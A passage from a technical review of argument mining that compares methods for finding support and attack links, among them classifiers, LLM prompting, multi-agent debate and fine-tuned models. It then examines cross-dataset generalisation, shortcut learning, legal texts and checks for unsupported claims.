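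On the test essays, this method raised the F1 for linked pairs from 0.508 to 0.585. In cross-validation on the training essays, Stab and Gurevych found that using the tree rules with only the classifier's links as weights lowered the F1 slightly, from 0.547 to 0.530. Adding the claim scores, which use all the accepted links in a paragraph to weigh each one, raised it to 0.598, so the improvement in links came from these scores. The final formula, which also includes the component labels, scored slightly lower on links, at 0.591, but was better at telling claims from premises. Dore, Faralli and Villata describe a related benefit in the *Proceedings of the 12th Argument mining Workshop* (2025). Their program combined the text of US presidential debates with information about the surrounding argument graph and outperformed earlier systems.

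However, the weights favour direct links to claims. Suppose the classifier finds P1 → C but misses P2 → P1. The formula gives P2 → P1 a weight of −0.08 and P2 → C a weight of 0.33, so the program attaches P2 (the cracks) directly to the claim, and P1 ("no longer safe") loses its only reason. Such errors were common. The program correctly recovered only 34.7% of the 98 serial arguments in the test essays, which Stab and Gurevych attribute to the weights. This weakness has a limited effect on the overall score because only about a fifth of the arguments in the whole collection are serial.

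The formula also tends to hide claims that have no stated reason. Suppose the bridge paragraph also contains "The city should repaint the railings", with no reason given, and the classifier and labelling program make no mistakes. The link from the railings to replacing the bridge still gets a weight of 0.30, because its target is a claim, so the program accepts the link and relabels the railings sentence as a premise. When a paragraph contains two claims, the program will nearly always relabel one of them this way, because the formula never gives a negative weight to a link whose target is a claim. Stab and Gurevych criticised an earlier method for joining all components into one tree, but their own formula nearly always does the same within a paragraph. A method can therefore be more accurate at finding links overall but worse at finding unsupported claims.

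### Asking a language model about each pair

A language model can judge a pair of statements without training on labelled arguments. In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) prompted Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo to classify pairs from several datasets, and tried GPT-4o-mini on samples. With suitable prompts, the general models significantly outperformed the best earlier system, which used RoBERTa, a BERT-type network. In one version of the task, the model chose between support and attack. This version assumes that the two statements are related, so it can't show that a claim has no support. The other version added "neither" as an option.

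The way a program extracts the model's answer also matters. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two methods on debates. One gets the model's confidence in each label from the prompt alone, while the other also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens. Both accept a relation only if the confidence in it exceeds that in the other two labels combined. With the prompt alone, 17.8% of the attacks the program found were between arguments by the same person, and 14.9% of the supports were between arguments by different people. Adding the probabilities reduced these shares to 7.2% and 1.1%. This suggests fewer errors, but only indirectly, because debaters sometimes concede a point to an opponent and a relation can be wrong even when its authorship is plausible.

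*From Argument Components to Graphs* tests whether models do better if they debate the difficult pairs. The system has four steps:

1. A "manager" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the paragraph with both components marked and estimates the probability of support, attack and no relation.
2. If the top probability is above 0.70, the system accepts that label without a debate. The researchers call this *confidence gating*.
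3. Otherwise, two copies of the model argue for the two most probable labels over two rounds. For the pair P2 and C, one might argue that cracks are a reason to replace the bridge, and the other that they bear only on its safety.
4. A "judge", the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the debate and picks a label. Its instructions are to choose "no relation" when neither side has grounded its case in the text.

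The researchers tested the system on 2,407 pairs from 80 student essays, using components that people had marked. The scores are macro F1 over the three labels:

| Method | Macro F1 | F1 for attack | F1 for no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0.562 | 0.383 | – |
| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.378 | 0.697 |
| Debate on uncertain pairs only | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.578 | 0.412 | 0.688 |
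| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.522 | 0.167 | 0.788 |

Debating every pair helped little, correcting 249 of the manager's labels but spoiling 236. With gating, the system debated only 332 pairs, correcting 84 labels and spoiling 48. When the manager was confident, it was usually right, and a debater could mislead the judge with a plausible case for the wrong label. In the *Proceedings of the 12th Argument Mining Workshop*, Ku, Shin and colleagues report that their models chose unstated premises more accurately after a debate, but did worse when forced to defend an assigned position, as the debaters in the gated system must.

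The evidence that gating beats a single strong model is weak. The gated system's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 0.007, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. They also chose the 0.70 threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs, which favours their system. Its advantage is largest for attacks, but the test set contains only 42 of them, so a few different answers could change the ranking.

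RoBERTa-large scored worst overall because it rarely recognised attacks, which made up only 160 of its training pairs. But it was the best at recognising unrelated pairs, with an F1 of 0.788. That score could matter more than macro F1 for finding unsupported claims, since a false support link makes an unsupported claim look supported.

These scores can't be compared with Stab and Gurevych's because two thirds of the pairs in the debate study were unrelated, compared with five sixths in Stab and Gurevych's study. Their score of 0.585 for linked pairs is the same as the gated system's only by coincidence.

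### Writing out all the links at once

A model can also read a whole paragraph and list its links, instead of answering a separate question about each pair. Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq (2025), in *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models to do this. The input is a text with numbered components, and the output is a list of pairs, each with a source and a target. If the components of the bridge sentence are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the correct output is [[1, 0], [2, 1]]. The program treats any pair not on the list as unlinked.

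This method does not guarantee a tree. The evaluation program discards component numbers that do not exist but keeps links that form a cycle. The model can at least consider the links it has already written, unlike a classifier that judges each pair separately.

On the student essays, the best model was a compressed version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its macro F1 for linked and unlinked pairs was 0.835, compared with 0.827 for the best earlier system and 0.751 for Stab and Gurevych's tree method. Annotators scored against each other reached 0.854. All of these scores are for components that people had marked. On 731 public comments about debt collection, the best score rose from 0.678 to 0.723.

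The fine-tuned model's score on the essays looks close to human accuracy partly because macro F1 gives half its weight to unlinked pairs, which are easier. Stab and Gurevych's 0.751, for example, is the average of 0.918 for unlinked pairs and 0.585 for linked ones. The fine-tuned model's small lead over the earlier system also depended on tags that Cabessa and colleagues had inserted to show whether a paragraph belonged to the introduction, body or conclusion. Without these tags, the same model scored 0.812, below the earlier system.

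Other variations show what the models rely on:

| Input to the compressed Llama 3 model | Macro F1 for links |
|---|---|
| One paragraph | 0.812 |
| One paragraph, with its position in the essay | 0.835 |
| One paragraph, with the correct label of each component | 0.928 |
| Whole essay | 0.656 |
| Whole essay, with the position of each paragraph | 0.770 |

The jump to 0.928 is less impressive than it looks because the correct labels identify exactly which components need a target. In these essays, every premise has one outgoing link and no claim has any within its paragraph, so the model only has to choose each premise's target. In practice, a program has to predict the labels too. When one model predicted labels, links and relation types together, it scored 0.807 on links.

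Once the links between components have been identified, telling support from attack is often easy. The best of the eight models scored 0.959 on this task, compared with 0.810 for the earlier system, but the worst scored 0.815. Because attacks are rare, a few mistakes can change the average considerably.

### Starting from the conclusion

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the main conclusion and looks for the reasons behind it. After listing the components, a language model identifies the conclusion. The system then asks which other components directly support or attack it, and repeats the question for each component in the answer until it finds no more reasons. For the bridge sentence, the model should identify "no longer safe" as the conclusion, then the cracks as its support, and then find that nothing supports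 the cracks. This takes at most one question per component, instead of one per pair.

To prevent cycles, the system considers only components it has not yet placed in the graph. As a result, an early mistake can be hard to undo. If the model lists both "no longer safe" and the cracks as direct reasons to replace the bridge, the system cannot later make the cracks a reason for "no longer safe". The resulting graph is too flat, like many of the trees that Stab and Gurevych's program produced.

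Optional steps try to place any leftover component, merge components that would form a cycle, and separate linked from convergent premises. The system can also write out unstated premises. One test argument predicts that a teacher will have to pass every student, because those who fail will leave and the college board does not want to lose their fees. The system added the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities. Without this premise, the board's wish to keep the fees does not support the prediction about the teacher.

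The researchers first tested the system on 42 arguments from a textbook, whose author had drawn a diagram of each. The system identified 92.5% of the main conclusions and 80.6% of the relations. The second figure covers only arguments where the system and the textbook had at least two components in common, so it largely leaves out cases where the system failed to find the components. The texts were also short, averaging about 330 characters, and came from a book written to teach argument analysis.

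The system did much worse on standard datasets. The researchers turned off the optional steps that these datasets could not score, and compared the results with those of an earlier system by Morio and colleagues. The scores are F1 for finding links, regardless of whether they are support or attack:

| System | Medical abstracts | Student essays |
|---|---|---|
| Pirozelli and colleagues, finding its own components | 0.208 | 0.004 |
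| Pirozelli and colleagues, given the correct components | 0.515 | 0.229 |
| Morio and colleagues, finding its own components | 0.397 | 0.557 |

The score of 0.004 is low partly because a link counted only if both of its components matched the annotators' boundaries exactly, and the system had no training on those boundaries. Many of its components came close to matching. When the researchers accepted any component that was at least 80% similar to the annotators' version, the F1 for components was above 0.60 on both datasets.

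Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding components is the main bottleneck, and they count their system's 0.515 on medical abstracts as an improvement on Morio and colleagues' 0.397. That comparison is unfair, because their system received the correct components and the earlier one had to find its own. The essay results also count against their conclusion, because their system found links far less accurately than the earlier one even with the correct components.

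They suggest that the essays are harder because they are longer. Cabessa and colleagues' results support this, since their model also did much worse on whole essays than on single paragraphs. The annotation rules may be another cause. In the essays, annotators linked premises only to statements in the same paragraph, while this system searches the whole text for reasons. Some of its "wrong" links could be reasonable connections between paragraphs that the rules did not allow annotators to record.

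### Why relations are harder than components

A component's boundaries and label often depend on nearby words, but a link can depend on two statements that are far apart. People also find links difficult to identify. Stab and Gurevych observed that their annotators agreed less about what a premise supports when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of reasons.

Connecting words are only a partial guide. In the bridge sentence, "because" marks the link from "no longer safe" to the claim, but only a colon marks the link from the cracks to "no longer safe". If the writer had started a new sentence about the cracks, nothing explicit would mark that link. Connecting words can also be ambiguous. Stab and Gurevych listed words that introduce a result of earlier statements and words that introduce a reason for one, and "Furthermore" and "So" are on both lists. Even when "because" clearly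 introduces a reason, the program still has to decide which statement that reason supports.

Relations also depend on what the writer leaves out. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* includes unstated premises and context among the things a model has to recognise. A program without the information that cracks can weaken a pier is unlikely to connect the inspectors' report with the safety of the bridge. The background knowledge of language models should help, but a model that can generate a rule connecting almost any two statements may report a link the writer never intended. This is why the judge in the debate system has instructions to reject connections with no basis in the text.

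The pairwise method cannot represent undercutting attacks, such as the objection that the cracks are only in the coating. This objection targets the arrow from the cracks to the danger, but the method allows only components as targets. With the objection included, the bridge argument has four components and 12 ordered pairs, none of which represents the objection correctly.

Pirozelli and colleagues deal with this by adding a node in the middle of the arrow. When the system finds an attack, it gives the model every inference that involves the attacked statement and prompts it to check whether one of them is the real target. If so, the system redirects the attack to the new node. Two people rated its handling of undercutting attacks in the textbook arguments at 2.90 out of 3 on average. However, only eight of the arguments contained such attacks, and the raters could give full marks where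 none was needed. If all the other arguments received a 3, the average for those eight was about 2.5.

If the cracks are only in the coating, the bridge may still be unsafe, but the inspectors' report is no longer a reason to think so. A program that records this objection as an ordinary attack on "it is no longer safe" presents it as evidence that the bridge is safe, and keeps the faulty support link.

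## How accurate is argument mining on documents unlike its training data?

Most of the scores so far come from programs trained and tested on texts from the same collection. Someone who wants to check a newspaper article or a company report usually has no labelled examples of that kind of text, so they have to use a program trained on other kinds. In the one such test mentioned so far, a program trained on medical abstracts did badly on student essays.

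### How far people agree

Some of the labels used to score programs are more reliable than others. For IAM, a collection of web texts on 123 topics, Li and colleagues report agreement between annotators of 0.79 on where components begin and end, 0.63 on stance (whether a claim is for or against the topic) and 0.57 on which evidence belongs to which claim. These are values of alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. These second-hand figures deserve some caution because Li and colleagues describe IAM as 69,000 Reddit threads, while Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, describe it as 66,523 sentences from various online platforms.

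The order of the three figures is still plausible, since Stab and Gurevych's annotators also had trouble with links. Low agreement on links is a problem for anyone looking for claims without a stated reason.

Annotators agree more when the questions are simpler. For the UKP corpus, seven crowd workers labelled more than 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, such as abortion and nuclear energy. They only had to decide whether a sentence was an argument for the topic, an argument against it or no argument. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* reports a κ of 0.723 for this corpus.

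Some collections also leave out the hardest cases. *LLMs for Argument Mining* (Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of online comments about gay marriage and the US Pledge of Allegiance. The annotators reached only moderate agreement, and the set's creators dropped every case in which no label had a majority, so programs are not tested on the comments that people found most confusing.

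### Every pairing of 17 datasets

Feger and colleagues ran the largest test of transfer between datasets. They reviewed 52 papers that introduced argument mining datasets between 2008 and 2024, and kept 17 English datasets whose labels they could reduce to whether a sentence contains an argument. The texts include student essays, medical abstracts, earnings calls, presidential debates, Wikipedia articles and tweets. The researchers drew 1,700 sentences from each dataset, half with an argument and half without. They used 60% for training, 20% for choosing the training settings and 20% for testing.

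The researchers compared four BERT-type models. BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT are standard models. The fourth, WRAP, had extra training to tell apart sentences that draw an inference and sentences that only give information. The researchers trained each model on one dataset at a time and tested it on all 17. This gave 289 pairings of training and test datasets per model, and in 272 of them the two datasets were different.

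The scores below are from the best of the four models for each pairing of training and test datasets. The mean macro F1 was 0.79 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. Of the transfers to a different dataset, 97% scored below that mean, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because half of the sentences contain an argument.

A few transfers worked well. BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific texts about sustainable development, and WRAP scored 0.79 on Wikipedia articles after training on online debates about vaccination. The first transfer was fairly easy, since both datasets contain abstracts from the medical database PubMed and define an argument by the presence of a claim.

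Real use would probably be harder than this experiment. The researchers chose the training settings with labelled sentences from the target dataset, which a user with a new kind of text would not have. Arguments can also be much rarer than in the experiment's even split. In the full Wikipedia dataset, only 1,546 of 86,963 sentences count as arguments. A program that finds 75% of the arguments and wrongly flags 25% of the other sentences would have a macro F1 of 0.75 on an even split. In 1,000 sentences from the full dataset, it would find about 13 of the 18 arguments and wrongly flag about 246 other sentences.

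Feger and colleagues then trained each model on 16 datasets together and tested it on the one they had left out. The table gives the best score among the four models for eight of the datasets:

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Web texts on 123 topics (IAM) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| US presidential debates | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Student essays | 0.78 | 0.69 |
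| Sentences on eight topics (UKP) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Comparisons of products and technologies (ACQUA) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Online debates on three topics (AFS) | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Online debates on four topics (AEC) | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Training on combined datasets raised the four models' average scores to between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 over all the single-dataset pairings. The researchers credit the variety of the training data, but the models were also trained on about 16 times as many sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. No model matched the score from training on the target dataset itself.

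WRAP did best overall, which the researchers attribute to its extra training. But part of its lead comes from how closely it matches the tweet dataset. Feger and Dietze had created both, and both rest on the distinction between inference and information. When trained on the other 16 datasets, WRAP scored 0.76 on the tweets, while the other models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Without the tweets, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa falls from 0.013 to 0.007.

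### Did the models learn topics instead of arguments?

*Shortcut learning* means relying on a clue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data but does not define it. If most of the arguments in a dataset are about vaccine safety and most of the other sentences are about clinic opening hours, a model can do well by recognising words about vaccine safety. Such a model will be of little use on essays about public transport.

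The 17 datasets make this shortcut easy to take. Feger and colleagues compared sentences with and without arguments on 24 general features, such as length, readability and parts of speech, and found them nearly identical on average. Vocabulary varied much more between datasets. On average, two datasets shared only 19% of their words, although they shared most of their function words ("it", "because", "against").

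The researchers deleted all function words, connectives and punctuation, about half of each sentence, to find out what the models needed. "They should increase more routes to make people transport easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". This removed the words that signal an argument on any subject, such as "should", "because" and "therefore", and left mostly words that indicate the topic.

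Most scores barely changed. Across all pairings, RoBERTa stayed at 0.57, DistilBERT fell from 0.56 to 0.55, and BERT fell from 0.58 to 0.56. WRAP fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.56, and only its drop was statistically significant.

These small changes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scores were already close to the 0.5 of random guessing and had little room to fall. The results within each dataset are more convincing. The best model's average score fell only from 0.79 to 0.73, with smaller drops on the medical abstracts (0.89 to 0.87) and UKP (0.79 to 0.78). A model can therefore do almost as well as usual on a familiar dataset without seeing words like "because". It does so by relying on content words, which differ between datasets, so it is not surprising that the skill does not transfer.

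The exception was AEC, where the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59. Its labels depend on whether a sentence from an online debate contains one of five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". Deleting those words removed the basis for the labels, which confirms that the deletion test can detect a reliance on function words.

However, the test has a weakness, because content words can be legitimate evidence of an argument. In ACQUA, where the arguments are comparisons, a word such as "faster" is part of what makes the sentence a comparison. Many arguments also have no connective, like the step from the cracks to the bridge's safety in the example from the first section, and a reader recognises them by their content. Feger and colleagues assumed that such implicit arguments were rare and did not analyse them separately. The results show that the models don't need the usual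 signals of argument, but some of what they use instead may be evidence of an argument and not just of its topic.

Training on 16 datasets together made the models somewhat more sensitive to deleting the words. RoBERTa and BERT each lost 0.03 and WRAP lost 0.04, and all three drops were statistically significant. This fits the shortcut explanation, because vocabulary from one topic is less useful when the training data covers many.

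### Conflicting definitions

The datasets define an argument differently, and Feger and colleagues accept that this also limits transfer. Eleven of the 17 define an argument by the presence of a claim, but some of these treat a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance on the topic. UKP requires evidence or reasoning. ACQUA counts comparisons as arguments, such as a sentence explaining why the writer chose one database program over another.

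By these definitions, "The city should replace the bridge" is an argument in a dataset labelled for claims, but not in UKP, because it gives no reason, or in AEC, because it contains none of the five expressions. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still lose points under another, so the 0.79 that models reach on their own datasets is too high a target for models tested on a different dataset. A human baseline would be a fairer target, such as the score of a person who learned one dataset's guidelines and then labelled another, but the study has none.

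The researchers cite the pattern of errors as evidence for conflicting definitions. On average, the models missed 22 of every 50 sentences with an argument but wrongly flagged only 13 of every 50 without one. This pattern does not seem to favour one explanation over the other, because a model that recognises arguments by familiar topic words would also miss many of them when those words are absent.

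Li and colleagues cite preliminary work in which automatically converting labels to a common scheme raised transfer scores by 6 to 8 points out of 100. The gap in Feger and colleagues' pairings was about 20 points. These results come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that differences in definitions explain a substantial part of the problem, but less than half.

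The two causes need different remedies. More varied training data should make models rely less on the shortcut, but someone checking a document still has to decide what counts as an argument before choosing a dataset or writing a prompt.

All of this concerns only whether a sentence contains an argument, but the later steps have similar problems. Gorur and colleagues note that earlier models for telling support from attack also performed unsatisfactorily across datasets.

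### Do large language models avoid the problem?

Feger and colleagues did not test large language models. A model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned doesn't learn the vocabulary of a single argument dataset, so there is reason to expect it to do better on unfamiliar text. *WIBA* (2024) reports an F1 between 0.80 and 0.86 for a fine-tuned model that detects arguments in three benchmark datasets. High benchmark scores are not enough to show that a model does better on unfamiliar text, though, because BERT-type models also score well on many benchmarks.

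*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, from March 2026, is more informative because it used no training examples. It tested ten models, from small versions of Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.2. On UKP, the models had to label each sentence as an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument. On Args.me, a collection from debate websites, they only had to choose between for and against. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time on UKP and 91.9% on Args.me.

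GPT-5.2's macro F1 on UKP was 0.77. The BERT-type models scored 0.79 after training on UKP and 0.70 after training on other datasets, but they only had to detect whether a sentence contained an argument, not which side it took. The samples differ, but GPT-5.2 seems to do about as well without fine-tuning as the older models do after training on UKP. Its accuracy was also fairly even across subjects, typically varying by 2 to 4 percentage points between datasets. However, UKP (2018) and Args.me (2019) are both public, so the models' original training data may have included them.

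The wording of the questions affected the results. When the researchers asked each question in four ways and took the most common answer, using the model's stated confidence to break ties, accuracy on UKP rose by 4.5 points on average. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 82.1% this way, compared with 80.4% for GPT-5.2.

The errors suggest that topic still influences which side these models assign to a sentence. Their most common mistake was to label a neutral sentence as an argument. In the death penalty debate, 43.2% of the errors by the three best models were neutral sentences labelled as opposing the death penalty. In the marijuana debate, the largest group of errors (33.0%) consisted of neutral sentences labelled as favouring legalisation. One of these described how criminals control the trade in cocaine even though the drug has medical uses. The researchers suspect that the models associate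 each topic with a position common in their training data.

Other errors could make supported claims look unsupported. In 2,030 cases, the models treated a factual statement as neutral information when it was evidence. For instance, gpt-oss-120b found no argument in a sentence reporting that students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake but had more trouble with sentences in which the writer concedes a point before making the opposite one.

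Some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors were probably errors in the UKP labels. One person relabeled all 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's answer under one prompt disagreed with the UKP label. This person changed the labels of 90 of the 205 sentences they considered borderline and 6 of the 237 they considered clear. The new labels agreed with GPT-5.2 in 87 of the 442 cases, so about 80% of its apparent errors still counted as errors.

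If those 87 answers count as correct, the model's accuracy on this topic rises from about 78% to 82%. The higher figure is probably too generous, because the annotator reviewed only sentences where the model and the labels disagreed. Checking the rest might have revealed cases where both were wrong.

### Harder tasks than spotting an argument

Labelling a single sentence is one of the easier tasks in argument mining. Ajjour and colleagues tested eleven models on 16 tasks from existing datasets. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average macro F1 of 0.536 from instructions alone and 0.597 with four worked examples. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.527 with examples. These averages give only a rough idea of performance because they combine tasks as different as recognising a conclusion in a court judgment and finding the exact boundaries of an argument in an essay.

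The researchers also tested whether training on other argumentation tasks prepares a model for a new one. The new task was to find argument boundaries in the web texts of Habernal and Gurevych, and the training data included the same task for essays, editorials and court judgments. A predicted boundary counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Model and training | F1 on web texts |
|---|---|
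| Mistral 22B, trained on these texts | 0.270 |
| GPT-4.1, no training | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, trained on all other tasks | 0.207 |
| Mistral 22B, trained on the other argument mining tasks, then on these texts | 0.194 |
| Mistral 22B, trained on all other tasks | 0.167 |

All eight models the researchers trained did worse when trained on the other tasks than when trained on the web texts themselves. More surprisingly, Mistral did worse when trained on other argument mining tasks and then on the web texts than when trained on the web texts alone. One would expect this if the datasets follow incompatible rules for where an argument starts and ends. But the researchers reused training settings from their earlier experiments, and these settings may not have suited training in two stages.

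Performance also varies by task in scientific writing. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without training them for the tasks. When asked which sentences of a grant abstract made a testable claim, o3 had an F1 of 0.92 and Gemini 0.91. Both did much worse at finding evidence, which required deciding whether a sentence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or did neither. Because 98% of the sentences did neither, o3 could get 99% of its answers right and still have an F1 of only 0.498.

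Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that the models cannot tell genuine evidence from irrelevant text, but their test may have been too small to support such a strong claim. All of their accuracy figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 examples. If so, only about four of the sentences were relevant, and one different answer could change the F1 considerably. On relevant sentences alone, o3 distinguished support from contradiction with an F1 of 0.865. Together, the two results suggest that judging a known piece of evidence is easier than finding it.

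None of these studies covers the stronger models released since GPT-5.2. Better models may well make fewer of the errors described here, but they cannot remove the disagreement between annotators.

### Online comments

Guida and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on more than 2,000 comments about six polarising subjects, including abortion, marijuana and Barack Obama's presidency. Each model received a comment and an argument, such as "Abortion is a woman's right", so it did not have to find arguments from scratch. It had to determine whether the comment used that argument, copy the relevant passage, and classify the comment as supporting or attacking the argument.

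The models were less accurate at deciding whether a comment used the argument than whether it supported or attacked it. Without examples, Gemini had a macro F1 of 0.72 and GPT-4o 0.68 on the first task, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 on the second. This fits the earlier finding that relation types are easy to classify once the links are known. When the models also had to classify the support or attack as explicit or implicit, their scores fell to 0.57 and 0.58.

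Fine-tuning raised the small Llama model's score on the first question from 0.65 to 0.76, higher than any prompted model's. RoBERTa, trained the same way, reached only 0.61. The training and test comments covered the same six subjects, so these scores measure accuracy on familiar text.

Gemini did best overall when given examples. About two thirds of its mistakes on the first question were false positives, in which it detected an argument the comment did not use. Among arguments against abortion, the share was 92%. Gemini often misclassified angry or sarcastic comments. When one writer called Obama a second Hitler and complained about the liberal media, Gemini labeled this as the argument that Obama was not eligible to lead.

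Such mistakes would hide unsupported claims unevenly, because the mistakes depend on how heated the language is and which side the writer takes.

Gemini was also less accurate on longer comments. The correlation between a comment's length and how much Gemini's extracted passage overlapped with the annotators' was −0.27. This correlation is modest, but the comments were short, with a median of about 480 characters.

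### Court decisions and other long documents

Court judgments are long and hard to label. In *Legal Argument Mining*, Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues reviewed 21 papers on the subject and found that a basic obstacle was the shortage of labelled data, which arises because annotators need legal training. One of the best-known datasets contains 42 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A clause in it can be both a conclusion and a premise, but a program that assigns one label per clause cannot record both.

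Some legal datasets are also easier than ordinary judgments. Liepiņa and colleagues describe a Spanish collection of family law decisions whose creators chose passages that were clear examples of their category and made sense on their own. A program could do well on these passages and still struggle with the rest of a decision.

Held and Habernal used a larger set of 373 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Legal experts had marked the arguments in them and sorted these into 15 types, such as applying the law to the case at hand, citing an earlier judgment or distinguishing the case from one. The researchers compared fine-tuned language models with a RoBERTa model that had extra training on legal texts. In the table, "weighted F1" is an average in which common types count for more:

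| Model and input | Argument or not, F1 | Types, macro F1 | Types, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal RoBERTa, one paragraph | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, one paragraph | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, with four earlier paragraphs | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned, whole judgment and guidelines | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four examples in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

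After training on judgments from the same court, all the models could separate arguments from other text in single paragraphs almost perfectly. Identifying the type of argument was much harder. Macro F1 exaggerates the difficulty because four of the 15 types occur only once each in the test set, so a model that missed only those four examples would score 0.73. But even among the common types, Llama's F1 was 0.57 for arguments about whether a measure was proportionate, compared with 0.81 for arguments that applied the law to the case.

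The researchers had expected more context to help, since the guidelines tell human annotators to read each paragraph in light of the ones before it. Adding four earlier paragraphs made little difference, and using whole judgments made the results far worse. Much of that drop occurred because the models failed to copy the text exactly while inserting tags, and one altered word invalidated a paragraph. Only 60% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's output was valid with whole judgments, compared with 99% with single paragraphs. The whole-judgment prompts also included the annotation guidelines, which had lowered this model's scores even with short inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that language models cannot follow an argument through a long document. A filter that forces exact copying, like the one Štulc and Drchal tested, might recover part of the loss.

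Cabessa and colleagues' model did not have to copy any text, yet it found links less accurately in whole essays than in single paragraphs, so length causes problems besides copying errors. Working one paragraph at a time avoids these problems, but it can make supported claims look unsupported. A judge may state a conclusion many pages after the reasons for it, and a program given only the paragraph containing the conclusion will report that it has no support.

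## Can a missing premise reveal an unsupported claim?

The simplest check for unsupported claims is to extract every claim in a document, look for a premise linked to each one, and flag the claims that have none. The check is useful only if the program correctly identifies which statements need a premise and rarely overlooks a premise that is there.

### Which statements need support?

The check originated in *Identifying Appropriate Support for Propositions in Online User Comments* (Park and Cardie, 2014). Park and Cardie studied Regulation Room, a Cornell University website where the public discusses proposed US regulations. Government agencies have to weigh reasons and evidence, so a comment that only states a preference has little influence. Some earlier researchers were looking for complete arguments, so they discarded statements without support. Park and Cardie kept these statements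 and asked what kind of support each one should have.

They divided 1,047 comments, on airline passengers' rights and home mortgages, into 9,476 sentences and clauses. Apart from 708 questions, greetings and the like, these fell into three types:

| Type of statement | Example | Suitable support | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, proposal or prediction | "Banning peanuts will reduce deaths" | A reason | 6,146 |
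| Fact that others could verify | "Peanuts do not kill people" | Evidence | 1,357 |
| The writer's own experience | "The flight attendant yelled at the passengers" | Evidence, but optional | 1,267 |

Evidence is optional for claims about personal experience because writers often have no proof of what happened to them or would have to reveal private documents to provide it. Agencies also want to hear such accounts even without proof.

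Two annotators agreed fairly well on the types, with a κ of 0.73. A support vector machine reached a macro F1 of 0.69, but its F1 was only 0.52 for facts that others could verify, the only type that requires evidence. About half of the statements it assigned to this type belonged to another, so a program that used its labels to prompt writers for evidence would often do so unnecessarily.

Park and Cardie left the search for existing support to later work. Park, Blake and Cardie (2015), in *Toward Machine-assisted Participation in eRulemaking*, then set out rules for what they called an *evaluable* argument:

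- A proposal or value judgment needs at least one reason.
- A factual statement needs either evidence (a source or personal experience) or another factual statement as a reason.
- An account of the writer's own experience needs nothing further.

The rules apply to every statement in a chain of reasons, so each chain has to end in a source or in personal experience. In the bridge argument, the proposal to replace the bridge has a reason, and so does the judgment that it is no longer safe. But "inspectors found cracks in two piers" is an unsupported factual statement, so the program would mark it as needing a source, such as the inspection report. If the writer had said "I saw cracks in two piers", the chain could end there.

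This deals with the problem that every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. However, the rules require only that the support be of the right type, so "I saw paint peeling on two piers" would also pass.

The researchers wanted commenters to get advice while they were still writing. Human moderators on Regulation Room already asked for reasons and evidence, but most commenters visited the site only once, so they never saw a request made after they had posted.

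In *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, Park and Cardie (2018) applied the scheme to 731 comments about debt collection. Cabessa and colleagues later tested their link-finding models on the same comments. Annotators found support for 51% of the proposals but only 28% of the value judgments. A program that correctly identified every unsupported proposal and value judgment would therefore flag about two thirds of these statements. A list that long might help a writer revise a comment, but it would be much less useful to an official deciding which comments to distrust.

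The annotators also disagreed about the links, with an agreement (alpha) of only 0.44 for support relations, compared with 0.65 for the types of statement. About three quarters of the links they recorded were between neighbouring statements, and Park and Cardie suggest that this is partly because nearby support is easier to notice. Some statements without recorded support may therefore have a reason elsewhere in the comment that the annotators missed.

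### Claims and evidence in peer reviews

In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) built a complete version of the check for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. Their dataset, SubstanReview, contains 550 reviews from natural language processing conferences. In the dataset, a claim is a subjective statement that praises or criticizes the paper. Evidence is whatever the reviewer offers to justify the claim, such as an example of the problem, an explanation of why it matters or a suggestion for solving it.

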